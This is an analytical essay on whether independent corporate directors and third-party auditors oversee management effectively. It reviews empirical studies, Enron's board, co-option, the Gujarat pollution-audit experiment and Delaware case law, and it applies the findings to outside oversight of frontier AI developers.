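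In *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the finance scholar Donald Bowen compared two groups of companies after the exchanges introduced a new definition of independence. Some companies complied without replacing anybody, because existing directors who had not counted as independent now did. Others had to bring in new people. Bowen argued that chance largely determined which group a company fell into. The companies that only relabeled their directors went on to perform significantly better, and the share of their investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28 percent higher.

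Bowen concluded that the departing directors had known valuable things about their companies. The relabeled boards were independent only on paper, since the directors' relationships with the chief executive had not changed. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that independence is always just a label, because companies that brought in new outsiders invested differently. Whether the outsiders stopped wasteful acquisitions or blocked good research they did not understand, they seem to have constrained management.

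### Enron's board

Enron, an energy company and then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001 after revelations about its accounts. Bhagat and Black counted eleven independent directors on its fourteen-member board, well above the majority that stock exchanges later required. The audit committee's chair was a former accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school.

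*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the board approved the arrangements that caused much of the damage. In June 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to set up and run a private investment fund, LJM1, that would do business with Enron, giving him an interest on both sides of every deal. Enron's code of conduct prohibited this unless the chief executive found that it would not harm the company. The chief executive, Kenneth Lay, who also chaired the board, agreed to waive the rule and asked the board to ratify his decision.

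The directors received the proposal by fax three days before a telephone meeting. The board's finance committee would normally have reviewed it first, but did not. In one hour, the board approved the fund and the waiver, and considered a stock split, a new corporate jet and an investment in a Middle Eastern power plant. It approved a second fund that October and a third a year later, each with another waiver. An accountant at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had asked in an internal email why any director "in his or her right mind" would agree to such a scheme. The funds eventually made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

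The directors' ignorance explains only part of this. Management sometimes misled them, but the audit committee had heard in February 1999 that Enron's accounting practices "push limits". The directors had the power to refuse the waivers, and several had the training to see the problem. But they could recall only two votes with any dissent over many years, and they usually met with managers in the room. Several were personally close to Lay. In 2000 each received cash and shares that Enron valued at about $350,000, more than twice the average at large US companies. The formal test of independence does not cover friendship with the chief executive or generous pay for board work.

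Fastow apparently did not expect the board to object. He approved the marketing document for the second fund before the board voted on the fund, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch released the document the day after the vote. One director received a copy in the mail and threw it away unread. The document named two more Enron finance officers as participants, neither of whom had a waiver.

Enron is limited evidence that formal independence is mostly a label. The subcommittee concluded that financial ties between the company and certain directors had compromised the board's independence, and it recommended a stricter formal test, which might have removed some of those directors. A famous failure also can't show how often similar boards turn down bad proposals, because those refusals rarely become public.

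### What the label may crowd out

The subcommittee also recommended that boards prohibit deals between a company and businesses that its senior staff own or run. A firm ban would have stopped Fastow's funds no matter how agreeable the directors were. Some legal scholars worry that faith in independent directors distracts from more direct safeguards.

In *The Fetishization of Independence* (2008), Usha Rodrigues objected to treating independence as a permanent status that a director either has or lacks. She argued that independent directors are useful mainly when managers have a conflict of interest, so the legal test should be whether a director is free of that particular conflict. Delaware's courts long took roughly this approach, but the state's 2025 amendments gave more weight to status. Urska Velikonja's *The Political Economy of Board Independence* (2014) attributes the popularity of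 independence rules to politics. On this account, the rules let lawmakers respond to a scandal without imposing much on managers, who would rather accept a few new board members than stricter regulation.

The claim that independence crowds out other reforms is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the laws that Congress would otherwise have passed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since it both set a rule on audit committees and restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Lawmakers can evidently adopt both kinds of safeguard when a scandal is large enough.

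### What a null result leaves open

Defenders of independent directors can reply that much of the skeptics' evidence concerns profit, and that a study of profit could find no effect even if independent directors prevented a good deal of misconduct. Stopping a fraud could easily reduce a company's reported profit, at least for a while, and most companies would not have committed one anyway. The 2019 meta-analysis of 135 studies did find less misconduct at companies with more independent boards. But this reply does not apply to Agrawal and Chadha or Mulgrew and Forker, who studied the accounts themselves.

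The law professor Jeffrey Gordon (2008) makes a broader defense of independent directors, arguing that they help make disclosure more accurate and improve compliance with the law, which benefits the public as well as the company. If investors can trust company accounts in general, even companies with weak boards may find it easier to raise money. Comparing companies' profits would miss any benefit that they all share. This is a good reason not to rely on such comparisons alone, but it does not show that the benefit exists.

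The relation between board independence and performance may also have changed over time. In *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, which covers 1998 to 2007, Bhagat and Bolton (2013) found that greater board independence was associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterward. Bhagat had been one of the original skeptics. The new rules may have produced more effective directors, but companies also faced new auditing requirements in those years, which may explain the change instead.

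An average effect of zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If outside directors add $5 million to profit at 50 companies and subtract $5 million at 50 others, the average effect across all 100 will be zero. Duchin and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they grouped companies by how hard it was for outsiders to learn about the business.

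## The case that independence works only for informed overseers

Some scholars think the evidence on independent directors is mixed because directors differ in how much they can find out. An outsider who understands the business can stop a bad decision, while one who doesn't may approve it or block a good one.

Outside directors usually know less about a firm than its managers do, because they have other jobs and get much of their information from the managers they are supposed to check. Information cost means how hard it is for an outsider to learn what insiders know. It is probably low at a supermarket chain, where a director can visit the stores and compare prices with rivals', and high at a biotechnology company whose value depends on unfinished experiments.

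### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a board's strictness can reduce what it learns. In simplified form, their model has three steps:

1. The chief executive knows something about the company that the directors don't, and decides whether to tell them.
2. The directors decide how closely to monitor the chief executive. They monitor more closely if they know more, because taking over a decision does more good when they understand it.
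3. If the monitoring succeeds, the directors make the decision. Otherwise the chief executive makes it with their advice, which is better if they know the facts.

The chief executive wants good advice but doesn't want to lose control. It is fairly safe to confide in a friendly board, meaning one that is reluctant to overrule the chief executive, but riskier to confide in a strict one. The chief executive may therefore withhold information from a strict board, and shareholders can end up better off with a friendly one.

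Suppose a company is about to launch a home battery. The chief executive knows that the battery sometimes overheats, but the directors don't. There is an even chance that engineers can fix the fault. If they can, the product will earn $20 million, or $40 million if the directors know about the fault and use their contacts to help. If they can't, a launch will end in a recall and cost $30 million.

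A strict board that knew about the fault would cancel the launch whenever engineers couldn't fix it, so the chance of cancellation is 50 percent. A friendly board would cancel only in the worst cases, so the chance is 10 percent. The chief executive gains $2 million if the directors help with a successful repair, and loses $4 million in pay and standing if they cancel. For now, the example leaves out the possibility that anyone would discover the chief executive had known about the fault.

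Telling the friendly board about the fault is worth 0.5 × $2 million − 0.1 × $4 million = $0.6 million to the chief executive, so the chief executive tells it. Telling the strict board is worth 0.5 × $2 million − 0.5 × $4 million = −$1 million, so the chief executive hides the fault and the board approves the launch.

| Board | Calculation, in $ million | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
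| Friendly, knows about the fault | 0.5 × 40 – 0.4 × 30 | $8 million |
| Strict, doesn't know | 0.5 × 20 – 0.5 × 30 | –$5 million |
| Strict, knows about the fault | 0.5 × 40 | $20 million |

The friendly board is much better for shareholders than an uninformed strict board. It is only slightly better for customers, because 40 percent of the time it still launches a battery that nobody can make safe, compared with 50 percent under the strict board. An overseer meant to protect the public needs both the information and the will to act on it.

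The best result requires a strict board that can learn about the fault. Suppose a chief executive caught hiding it would be dismissed and lose $10 million. Telling the strict board costs the chief executive $1 million on average, so hiding the fault is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. An auditor or employee who might talk to the directors could therefore change what the chief executive tells them, even without ever talking to them.

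The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often executives behave this way. But the problem is real, and OpenAI's board said it dismissed its chief executive in 2023 for a lack of candor. Adams and Ferreira also considered two-tier boards, such as those in Germany, which separate supervision from management. Executives have less to fear from asking for advice if the advisers can't take over the decision.

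### Companies that had to add outsiders

To test whether information matters in practice, researchers need companies that did not choose their own boards. Atanasov and Black (2015), in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, surveyed 22 journals from 2001 to 2011 and found 863 empirical studies of the effects or correlates of corporate governance. Only 75 used an external shock, such as a new law, to help identify a cause.

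Researchers used the US reforms of 2002 and 2003 to compare companies that had to make their boards more independent with companies that already complied. Suppose two similar retailers each have ten directors, six of them independent at the first company and four at the second. A new rule requires an independent majority, so the second company must add at least three independent directors or remove some insiders, while the first needs no change. If the second company's profits then rise relative to the first's, its own desire for outsiders can't be the explanation, because the law required the change.

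The study by Duchin and colleagues, which appeared in its final form in 2010, compared companies' performance in 2000 and 2005. Its main results rely on the requirement that audit committees consist only of independent directors, and not on the rule that required a majority on the whole board, according to Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*. In outline, the method was as follows:

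1. Identify the companies that did not yet meet the audit committee rule in 2000.
2. Use that fact to predict how much each company's share of independent directors would change. The prediction is meant to leave out changes that companies made for their own reasons.
3. Score each company's information cost from stock analysts' forecasts of its profit. The score is higher if few analysts follow the company, if their forecasts disagree, or if their average forecast turns out to be far from the profit that the company announces.
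4. Test whether the predicted change in the board had a different effect at companies with different scores.

The last step amounts to estimating this equation:

**change in performance = b × D + c × (D × information cost) + other factors**

*D* is the predicted change in the share of independent directors, and the information cost score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers found that *b* was positive and *c* negative. Outsiders therefore improve performance at a company with a score of 0, but the benefit shrinks as the score rises and eventually turns into a loss. With invented values of 0.2 for *b* and –0.4 for *c*, the benefit would disappear at a score of 0.5.

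Tung reports what the published estimates imply for a 10 percent increase in the share of independent directors:

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (profit relative to assets) | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
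| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

When the researchers ignored information cost, they found no significant effect on any of the three measures. This fits the earlier studies that found no effect, and suggests that those studies averaged gains and losses together.

These results raise the question of why companies that would have benefited from outsiders had not already appointed them. In their 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues suggest that chief executives prefer boards of insiders for their own reasons. Suppose a board controlled by outsiders is worth $10 million more than one controlled by insiders when outsiders can easily understand the company (step 0 on a scale of information cost), and that this advantage falls by $2 million with each step up. Shareholders should want outsiders up to step 5. But if the chief executive chooses the board and personally values a board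 of insiders at an extra $6 million, the company will choose outsiders only below step 2. A rule requiring outsiders would then add $4 million to the value of a company at step 3 and subtract $6 million from the value of one at step 8.

Real companies seem to take information cost into account, but only slightly. By one estimate Tung cites, the share of independent directors was only 2.7 percent lower at companies with the highest information cost than at those with the lowest. We can't infer from this pattern whether companies chose well, because in the 2007 draft's model even a self-interested chief executive becomes less willing to accept outsiders as information cost rises.

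The effect of information cost remained when the researchers adjusted for directors' financial expertise, academic jobs and executive experience, and expertise had no significant effect on performance. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with a financially expert independent director corrected their accounts much less often, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different outcomes. An accountant may prevent errors without raising profits. Expertise also can't replace access to information. A finance professor on the board may know what to ask about a fund like Enron's LJM1, but can't ask it without knowing that the fund exists.

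### Honest accounts and lost knowledge

Accounting researchers used the same reforms to study earnings management. *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2015) compared companies that had to create an independent board majority with companies that already had one. The sample covered 1,587 firms from 2000 to 2005, according to Singapore Management University's *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management*. Earnings management did not fall significantly on average at the companies that had to change, but it did at those where outside directors could easily get information.

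So the university's title is broader than the finding. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they looked at audit committees and when they used other measures of information cost and earnings management, so the pattern does not depend on one way of estimating discretionary accruals. The pattern may also help explain why earlier studies of accounts disagreed, since an effect could appear in a sample of large, well-known companies but not in a sample of obscure ones.

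*Revisiting board independence mandates* (Bowen and Taillard, 2025) examined what boards lost when directors left. It developed the comparison Bowen described in 2017 between companies that could relabel existing directors as independent and companies that had to replace them. Which group a company fell into often depended on dates, because a former employee could now count as independent only if they had left the company long enough ago.

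Return on assets fell 2.7 percentage points at the companies that had to replace directors, relative to those that could relabel them. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $27 million a year. The companies that replaced directors also had higher overheads and less productive workers, and kept fewer former employees on their boards. Bowen and Taillard attributed the decline to the loss of directors who understood the company, after ruling out the disruption of changing directors and the possibility that relabeled directors were more loyal to the chief executive.

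This is good evidence that knowledge of a particular company is valuable on a board. It is weaker evidence that such knowledge helps directors constrain management, because a former employee could improve profits by giving good advice without opposing the chief executive. The new directors were more likely to join monitoring committees, and the study does not show that they monitored badly.

### Whether outsiders make a company easier to understand

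How hard a company is to understand depends partly on its managers, who decide how much to disclose. Outside directors can press managers to disclose more, so they may still be useful at companies that are hard to understand.

Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, tested this with 1,849 firms and the rule that required an independent majority. They used part of the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for shares to estimate how much more insiders knew than outsiders. That part protects dealers against customers who know more about the company, so when it shrinks, outsiders are presumably at less of a disadvantage.

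The typical company that had to change raised its share of independent directors by 18 percentage points, or nearly two people on a board of ten. The part of the price gap that reflects unequal information fell by roughly 6 percent. Managers at these companies published forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. The improvement came partly before the boards changed and partly afterward. Managers may have disclosed more to attract directors who would not join an opaque company, and the new directors may then have demanded further disclosure.

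The study also found a limit that fits Adams and Ferreira's theory. Armstrong and colleagues looked separately at companies whose managers were probably entrenched, because insiders owned a lot of the shares or many independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. After the boards of these companies became more independent, management forecasts became less precise and, to some extent, less frequent. Powerful executives may have responded to stricter boards by saying less. However, entrenchment made no significant difference to the study's other measures of transparency, and public forecasts are only an indirect sign of what executives tell the board in private.

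Companies also had a lot of freedom in how they obeyed the rules. *Race to board independence* (Di Meo, García Osma and Grande-Herrera, 2021) describes a board with four insiders and two independent directors. The company could replace two insiders with outsiders, making four of six directors independent, or keep all four insiders and add three outsiders, making five of nine independent. Both boards meet the rule, but the chief executive keeps all their old allies on the second.

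The researchers examined 1,257 companies that fell short of the new requirements. They called a company a "serious" complier if it acted in 2001 or 2002 and removed directors who were not independent. A "label" complier waited until 2003 or 2004, kept those directors, and enlarged its board to add outsiders. Financial reporting improved at the serious compliers and got worse at the label compliers. Independent directors hired during the rush to comply were more likely to lose their seats later, while directors who had lost seats for not being independent tended to regain some.

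This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the information gap fell more at companies that enlarged their boards. A bigger board may add people who ask for information without giving them enough votes to change the accounts. The two studies also measured different things. Di Meo and colleagues combined board size with timing, so late compliance may explain part of their result. Companies that acted early probably already cared more about good accounts, which brings back the self-selection problem that the reforms were supposed to remove.

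### How much the forced changes can prove

The studies of forced independence are convincing only if the companies that had to change would otherwise have developed like those that did not. Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, reexamined the work of Duchin and colleagues and found this doubtful, because the two groups were already following different trends before the reforms, in performance or in other important characteristics. If a group's profits were already falling in 1999, a further fall by 2005 is weak evidence of its new directors' effect.

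Atanasov and Black then restricted the comparison to companies that were similar before the reforms. In this balanced sample, failing to meet the audit committee rule no longer predicted a significant change in the share of independent directors. The second step of the method therefore failed, leaving no basis for estimating an effect on performance. They found that the problems extended to other papers that used the same reforms, which also casts doubt on the studies of earnings management and transparency. The dispute dates back to at least 2015, when Duchin and colleagues posted comments on an earlier version.

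This is the most serious objection to the published estimates, and the exact percentages in the table above deserve little trust. But it doesn't show that information is irrelevant, because a method that can't measure an effect can't rule it out. Atanasov and Black themselves wrote in 2015 that an imperfect shock-based study is often more convincing than the alternatives. Bowen and Taillard's work is less vulnerable to the objection because their two groups of companies followed parallel paths before the reforms.

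The agreement among the other studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Duchin and colleagues studied many of the same kinds of companies as Chen and colleagues, in the same years and under the same reforms. If something else happened between 2000 and 2005 to companies that were easy for outsiders to learn about, it could have produced both results.

Evidence from other countries has not settled the matter. *Regulatory reforms, board independence and earnings quality* (Amin and Cumming, 2023) describes how independent directors became more common in Singapore and Vietnam after both countries introduced new governance rules in 2012. Vietnam required independent directors to hold at least a third of board seats. Tran (2020) studied 523 Vietnamese companies from 2009 to 2016 and found no significant relationship between board independence and earnings management. That matches the American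 average, but an average can't show whether the rule helped at companies that outsiders could easily understand.

A larger comparison of board reforms in 41 countries found that the reforms increased companies' value. Critics then argued that most of the results disappeared under newer statistical methods. The original researchers, Fauver, Li and colleagues, defended the results in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021).

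Analysts' forecasts are also an imperfect measure of what directors can learn. Tung points out that directors have much better access than analysts, so a company that confuses the stock market may be clear to its board. Managers also influence the measure by choosing how much guidance to give analysts. A chief executive who wants to avoid scrutiny might withhold information from both analysts and directors. The results would then partly reflect how secretive managers are, and not only how complicated their businesses are.

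### Where a frontier AI developer would fall

None of these studies measured how well outsiders can oversee the safety of a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models), so placing one on the scale is an inference. The studies' own measures are misleading for this purpose. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would probably score low on information cost because many analysts follow it. But those analysts forecast its profit, which they could do accurately without knowing whether its next model could help a novice make a weapon. A developer without publicly traded shares may have no such forecasts to measure.

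It makes more sense to adapt the three measures to safety. The number of outsiders who can test a model thoroughly before its release could replace the number of analysts. The extent to which experts disagree about what the model can do could replace the spread of profit forecasts, and how often its behavior after release surprises them could replace forecast error. A frontier developer would probably have a high information cost on all three measures, because few outsiders get full access to an unreleased model, much of the relevant evidence is confidential, and experts disagree about the dangers.

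Part of this difficulty is uncertainty that everyone shares, which Duchin and colleagues distinguish from information that only insiders have. If a developer's own engineers don't know what a model will do, an outside overseer is at no disadvantage to them and may even be more willing to admit the uncertainty. The theory applies more directly to things managers do know, such as poor test results, a shortened testing schedule or a warning from an employee.

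The finding that poorly informed outsiders lower profits doesn't apply directly to AI safety oversight. A safety committee that delays a dangerous model may be doing its job well, even though it will probably lower the developer's profit that year. An uninformed committee could do harm by holding up a harmless product, approving a dangerous one or asking for tests that miss the problem, while its approval reassures everyone else.

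A developer can make it easier for its overseers to get information. It can give them the full test results instead of a summary, pay for testers the overseers choose, and let them question staff without managers present. In the battery example, a chance of discovery just above one in ten was enough to make the chief executive tell a strict board about the fault. At an AI developer, the chance of discovery depends heavily on whether an engineer worried about a model can reach the overseers without going through management.

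## Who chooses the overseers, and what ties they have

Information is only useful to an overseer who is willing to act on it. A director can pass the formal test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive or be an old friend. Such directors should be about as strict as other independent directors if the test captures what matters, and more lenient if independence is mostly a label. Adams and Ferreira's theory complicates this comparison, because a chief executive may confide in a friendly board and get better advice from it.

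### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

The NYSE requires a committee of independent directors to nominate board members, but Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) point out in *Co-opted Boards* that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. The researchers therefore sorted directors by whether they joined the board before or after the current chief executive took office. A director who joined before may have helped to hire the chief executive, while one who joined after may feel some loyalty to the person who approved the appointment.

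They used these dates to define two measures:

**co-option = directors appointed under the current chief executive ÷ all directors**

**non-co-opted independence = independent directors appointed before the current chief executive took office ÷ all directors**

Take a board of ten with eight independent directors, five of whom joined under the current chief executive. The other two members are the chief executive and the finance chief, who were both on the board before her promotion. The board is 80 percent independent by the usual measure, but its non-co-opted independence is only 30 percent. If two of the three longer-serving independent directors then retire and new independent directors replace them, the usual measure does not change at all:

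| | Today | After two retirements |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 80% | 80% |
| Co-option | 50% | 70% |
| Non-co-opted independence | 30% | 10% |

The same count works for any group of overseers, including the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors.

Real boards change in much the same way. Coles and colleagues studied about 1,500 large, medium and small listed US companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69 percent of directors were independent and 47 percent were co-opted, meaning they joined after the chief executive took office. Only about a third were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office. Co-option rose steadily over a chief executive's tenure, while independence stayed roughly constant. A chief executive with the bargaining power that Hermalin and Weisbach described could therefore gain a more sympathetic board without reducing its formal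 independence.

The researchers then tested whether co-option predicted what boards did. They compared companies with average co-option and companies one standard deviation higher, at about 79 percent. All the estimates adjusted for the board's formal independence, so they could also see whether independence itself made a difference:

| Outcome | Where co-option was higher | Where formal independence was higher |
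|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after poor share returns | Link almost two-thirds weaker | No significant difference |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | No sign of lower pay |
| Spending on buildings and equipment, relative to assets | 3% higher | Lower, but only weakly significant |

Co-opted directors who passed the independence test showed the same pattern as co-opted directors in general, and seemed to account for most of it. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive showed the opposite pattern. When they held more of the board's seats, dismissal was more closely tied to poor returns, and pay and investment were lower. This suggests that studies of board independence often find no effect partly because the usual measure combines two groups of directors who behave differently.

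The investment result is the least informative of the three. Coles and colleagues could not tell whether the extra spending was wasteful, and the result was no longer significant when they compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself. Their measure of dismissal was also crude, because they counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed.

A more basic doubt is whether co-option causes lenient oversight. Successful chief executives earn a lot and keep their jobs for a long time, which gives them many years to fill board seats. Directors who have watched one for a decade may also have good reason to treat a single bad year as bad luck. The researchers adjusted for company performance and the chief executive's tenure, and also tried removing the part of co-option that tenure could explain. The pay result barely changed, but the dismissal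 result weakened and was no longer statistically significant in the version with the most adjustments. The dismissal result weakened less when they gave more weight to co-opted directors with long service.

The stock exchanges' new independence rules also provided a natural experiment. Companies without an independent majority generally complied by adding directors, all of whom joined under the current chief executive. Rules intended to make boards stricter therefore also increased co-option. In this test, co-option's link with pay remained strong, its link with dismissal was only weakly significant, and its link with investment was not significant.

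The pay estimate is large enough to call for caution. It implies that a chief executive with a fully co-opted board would earn more than twice as much as one with no co-opted directors, while the main comparison implies a difference of about 22 percent. Atanasov and Black object that in other studies of these reforms, the companies forced to change already differed from the rest, and the same may well be true here. The evidence that co-opted directors are more lenient is mostly correlational, but it is consistent enough to take seriously.

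### What later studies of co-option found

Researchers have since studied how co-option relates to many other outcomes, mostly at US companies, and the studies of accounting and misconduct are the most relevant here. Cassell and colleagues (2018) found more misstated accounts and larger discretionary accruals at companies where more of the audit committee was co-opted. The association was weaker where the committee's chair had accounting expertise, which fits Agrawal and Chadha's finding that companies with a financially expert director were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. Zaman and colleagues (2021) found more corporate misconduct where more of the board was co-opted. In Australian pension funds, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that only independent directors who were not co-opted were associated with better returns and lower fees.

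Co-option may also weaken the threat of a takeover, which Fama and Jensen expected to discipline failing boards. In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Miah, Hasan and Mollah report that US companies with more co-opted directors had more defenses against hostile takeovers from 2012 to 2022, whether or not those directors were formally independent. However, Lee and colleagues (2021) found fewer such defenses at companies with co-opted boards. One possible explanation is that a chief executive with a sympathetic board has less need of them.

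*The bright side of co-opted boards* found more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, mainly because of co-opted directors who were formally independent. Chief executives at these companies were less likely to lose pay or their jobs over poor results, which may have made them more willing to fund research that could fail. This innovation helps companies that depend on research, but it relies on the same leniency that Coles and colleagues found. A chief executive with little fear of dismissal can also take risks whose harms fall on the public.

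### Friends who pass the test

Co-option is a rough measure of loyalty based on when a director joined the board. Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for personal ties directly. They counted a director as independent only if he or she passed the formal test and had no social ties to the chief executive, such as having attended the same university. Companies whose boards met this stricter standard paid their chief executives less.

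A chief executive can also find a sympathetic director without knowing the person. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012) studied stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had previously covered. The analysts' published opinions showed what they had thought of these companies before joining. Companies tended to pick analysts who had been unusually optimistic about them and whose records were relatively poor. A list of forbidden ties wouldn't rule out such directors, because a favorable opinion isn't a tie.

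Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015) found that fraud was more likely, and less likely to be detected, where the chief executive had appointed more of the company's top executives and directors. Connections to the chief executive through past jobs, education and clubs made no significant difference. For fraud at least, being appointed by the chief executive seems to matter more than having known them beforehand.

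When the stock exchanges' rules forced companies to find more independent directors, some appointed outsiders with social or professional connections to their chief executives. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, called such directors friendly and examined 13,547 yearly observations of US companies from 2000 to 2010. Nearly all of the friendly directors would have passed the formal test of independence.

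The share of friendly directors rose by about 6 percentage points at companies that had lacked an independent majority and hardly changed at companies that already had one. By 2010 the first group had twice as many friendly directors as before the reforms. The increase was larger at small, young companies that few analysts followed. Armstrong and colleagues found that the typical company that had to change raised its share of independent directors by 18 points. The samples differ, but a rough comparison suggests that friends of the chief executive filled perhaps a third of the new independent seats.

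Wintoki and Xi's interpretation is benign. Small, young companies are hard for outsiders to understand, and many had relied on insiders for advice before the reforms. Friends were a sensible substitute because the chief executive was willing to confide in them and they needed less time to learn the business. The companies that added them did not become less profitable.

The researchers considered three other explanations:

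- *Badly run companies were evading the rules.* If so, the companies that added friends should have had other signs of poor governance. They were no less profitable than other companies before the reforms, and adding friends was not associated with having few large shareholders, strong takeover defenses or a chief executive who also chaired the board.
- *Companies in a hurry picked whoever was easiest to find.* This should have happened most in places with few local executives to recruit, but it did not.
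- *The sudden demand for directors drew in many new people, some of whom happened to know the chief executive.* In that case, it should not matter who proposed a candidate. But chief executives were more likely to nominate friendly directors than large shareholders or recruitment firms were.

These tests make it less likely that badly run companies were deliberately evading the rule, but they don't show that friendly directors were good overseers. Even the benign interpretation assumes that friends monitor a chief executive less closely, which is part of why they were less burdensome for the company. Under either interpretation, companies could satisfy the rule without accepting all the stricter oversight it was meant to bring.

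The evidence on performance is also divided. Wintoki and Xi cite a study by Fracassi and Tate (2012) that found friendly directors reduced company performance on average. Wintoki and Xi argue that the effect depends on the company, and that a rule against friendly directors could hurt small, young companies. But they suggest that regulators may need to consider social and professional connections when defining independence.

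### Auditors whom the polluter did not choose

Companies choose their own boards, and all of these studies have to work around that because nobody has assigned directors to companies at random. Researchers have, however, run a randomized experiment with factory auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change who chose and paid the auditors.

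Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Formal safeguards required auditors to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

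The safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. An auditor who did the work and reported a violation would have spent more money and probably lost the client.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

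1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

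Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants in the old system, without using the results to judge those auditors. At these plants, auditors had reported that 93 percent of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were within the legal limit. The engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit:

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' rechecks |
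|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor and a central fund paid | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

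The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. The dirtiest plants cut pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

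This is the clearest evidence that it matters who picks and pays an overseer, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from each of those two changes or from the rechecks and bonuses. The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one alone. They also doubted that some parts would work alone, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own.

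Increasing oversight without these changes had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the project's funder, describes preliminary results from a second experiment, in which the regulator increased its own inspections from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought the inspections had little effect because several steps still remained before a penalty.

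Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price.

Company directors judge whether a plan is wise, whereas these auditors measured something that an engineer could measure again ten days later. The auditors also reported to a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. The outside experts who test AI models before release are more like the auditors, because a second team can repeat many of their tests. Like the auditors in the old system, testers whom a developer chooses and pays have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

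### How Delaware courts judge ties

Companies have had less reason to worry about their directors' personal ties since Delaware changed its law in 2025. Before that, the state's courts looked at each director's circumstances, often when shareholders wanted to sue executives on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders had to show that too few directors could consider the question impartially. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the state's Supreme Court required specific facts that created a reasonable doubt about the directors' independence.

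Those facts could include friendship, but only a close one. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the court found that moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart did not prevent her company's directors from judging her impartially. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), it doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a private plane with the company's controlling shareholder. The formal test would not have disqualified her, because sharing a plane with a shareholder is not a tie to the company.

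Under the older approach, judges asked about directors' personal ties, but it was still hard for shareholders to convince them that those ties were disqualifying. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a pension fund wanted to sue over a plan involving Facebook's shares. The Delaware Supreme Court considered the disputed directors one at a time, including Netflix's Reed Hastings and the investor Peter Thiel, and found that the fund had not alleged enough about any of them.

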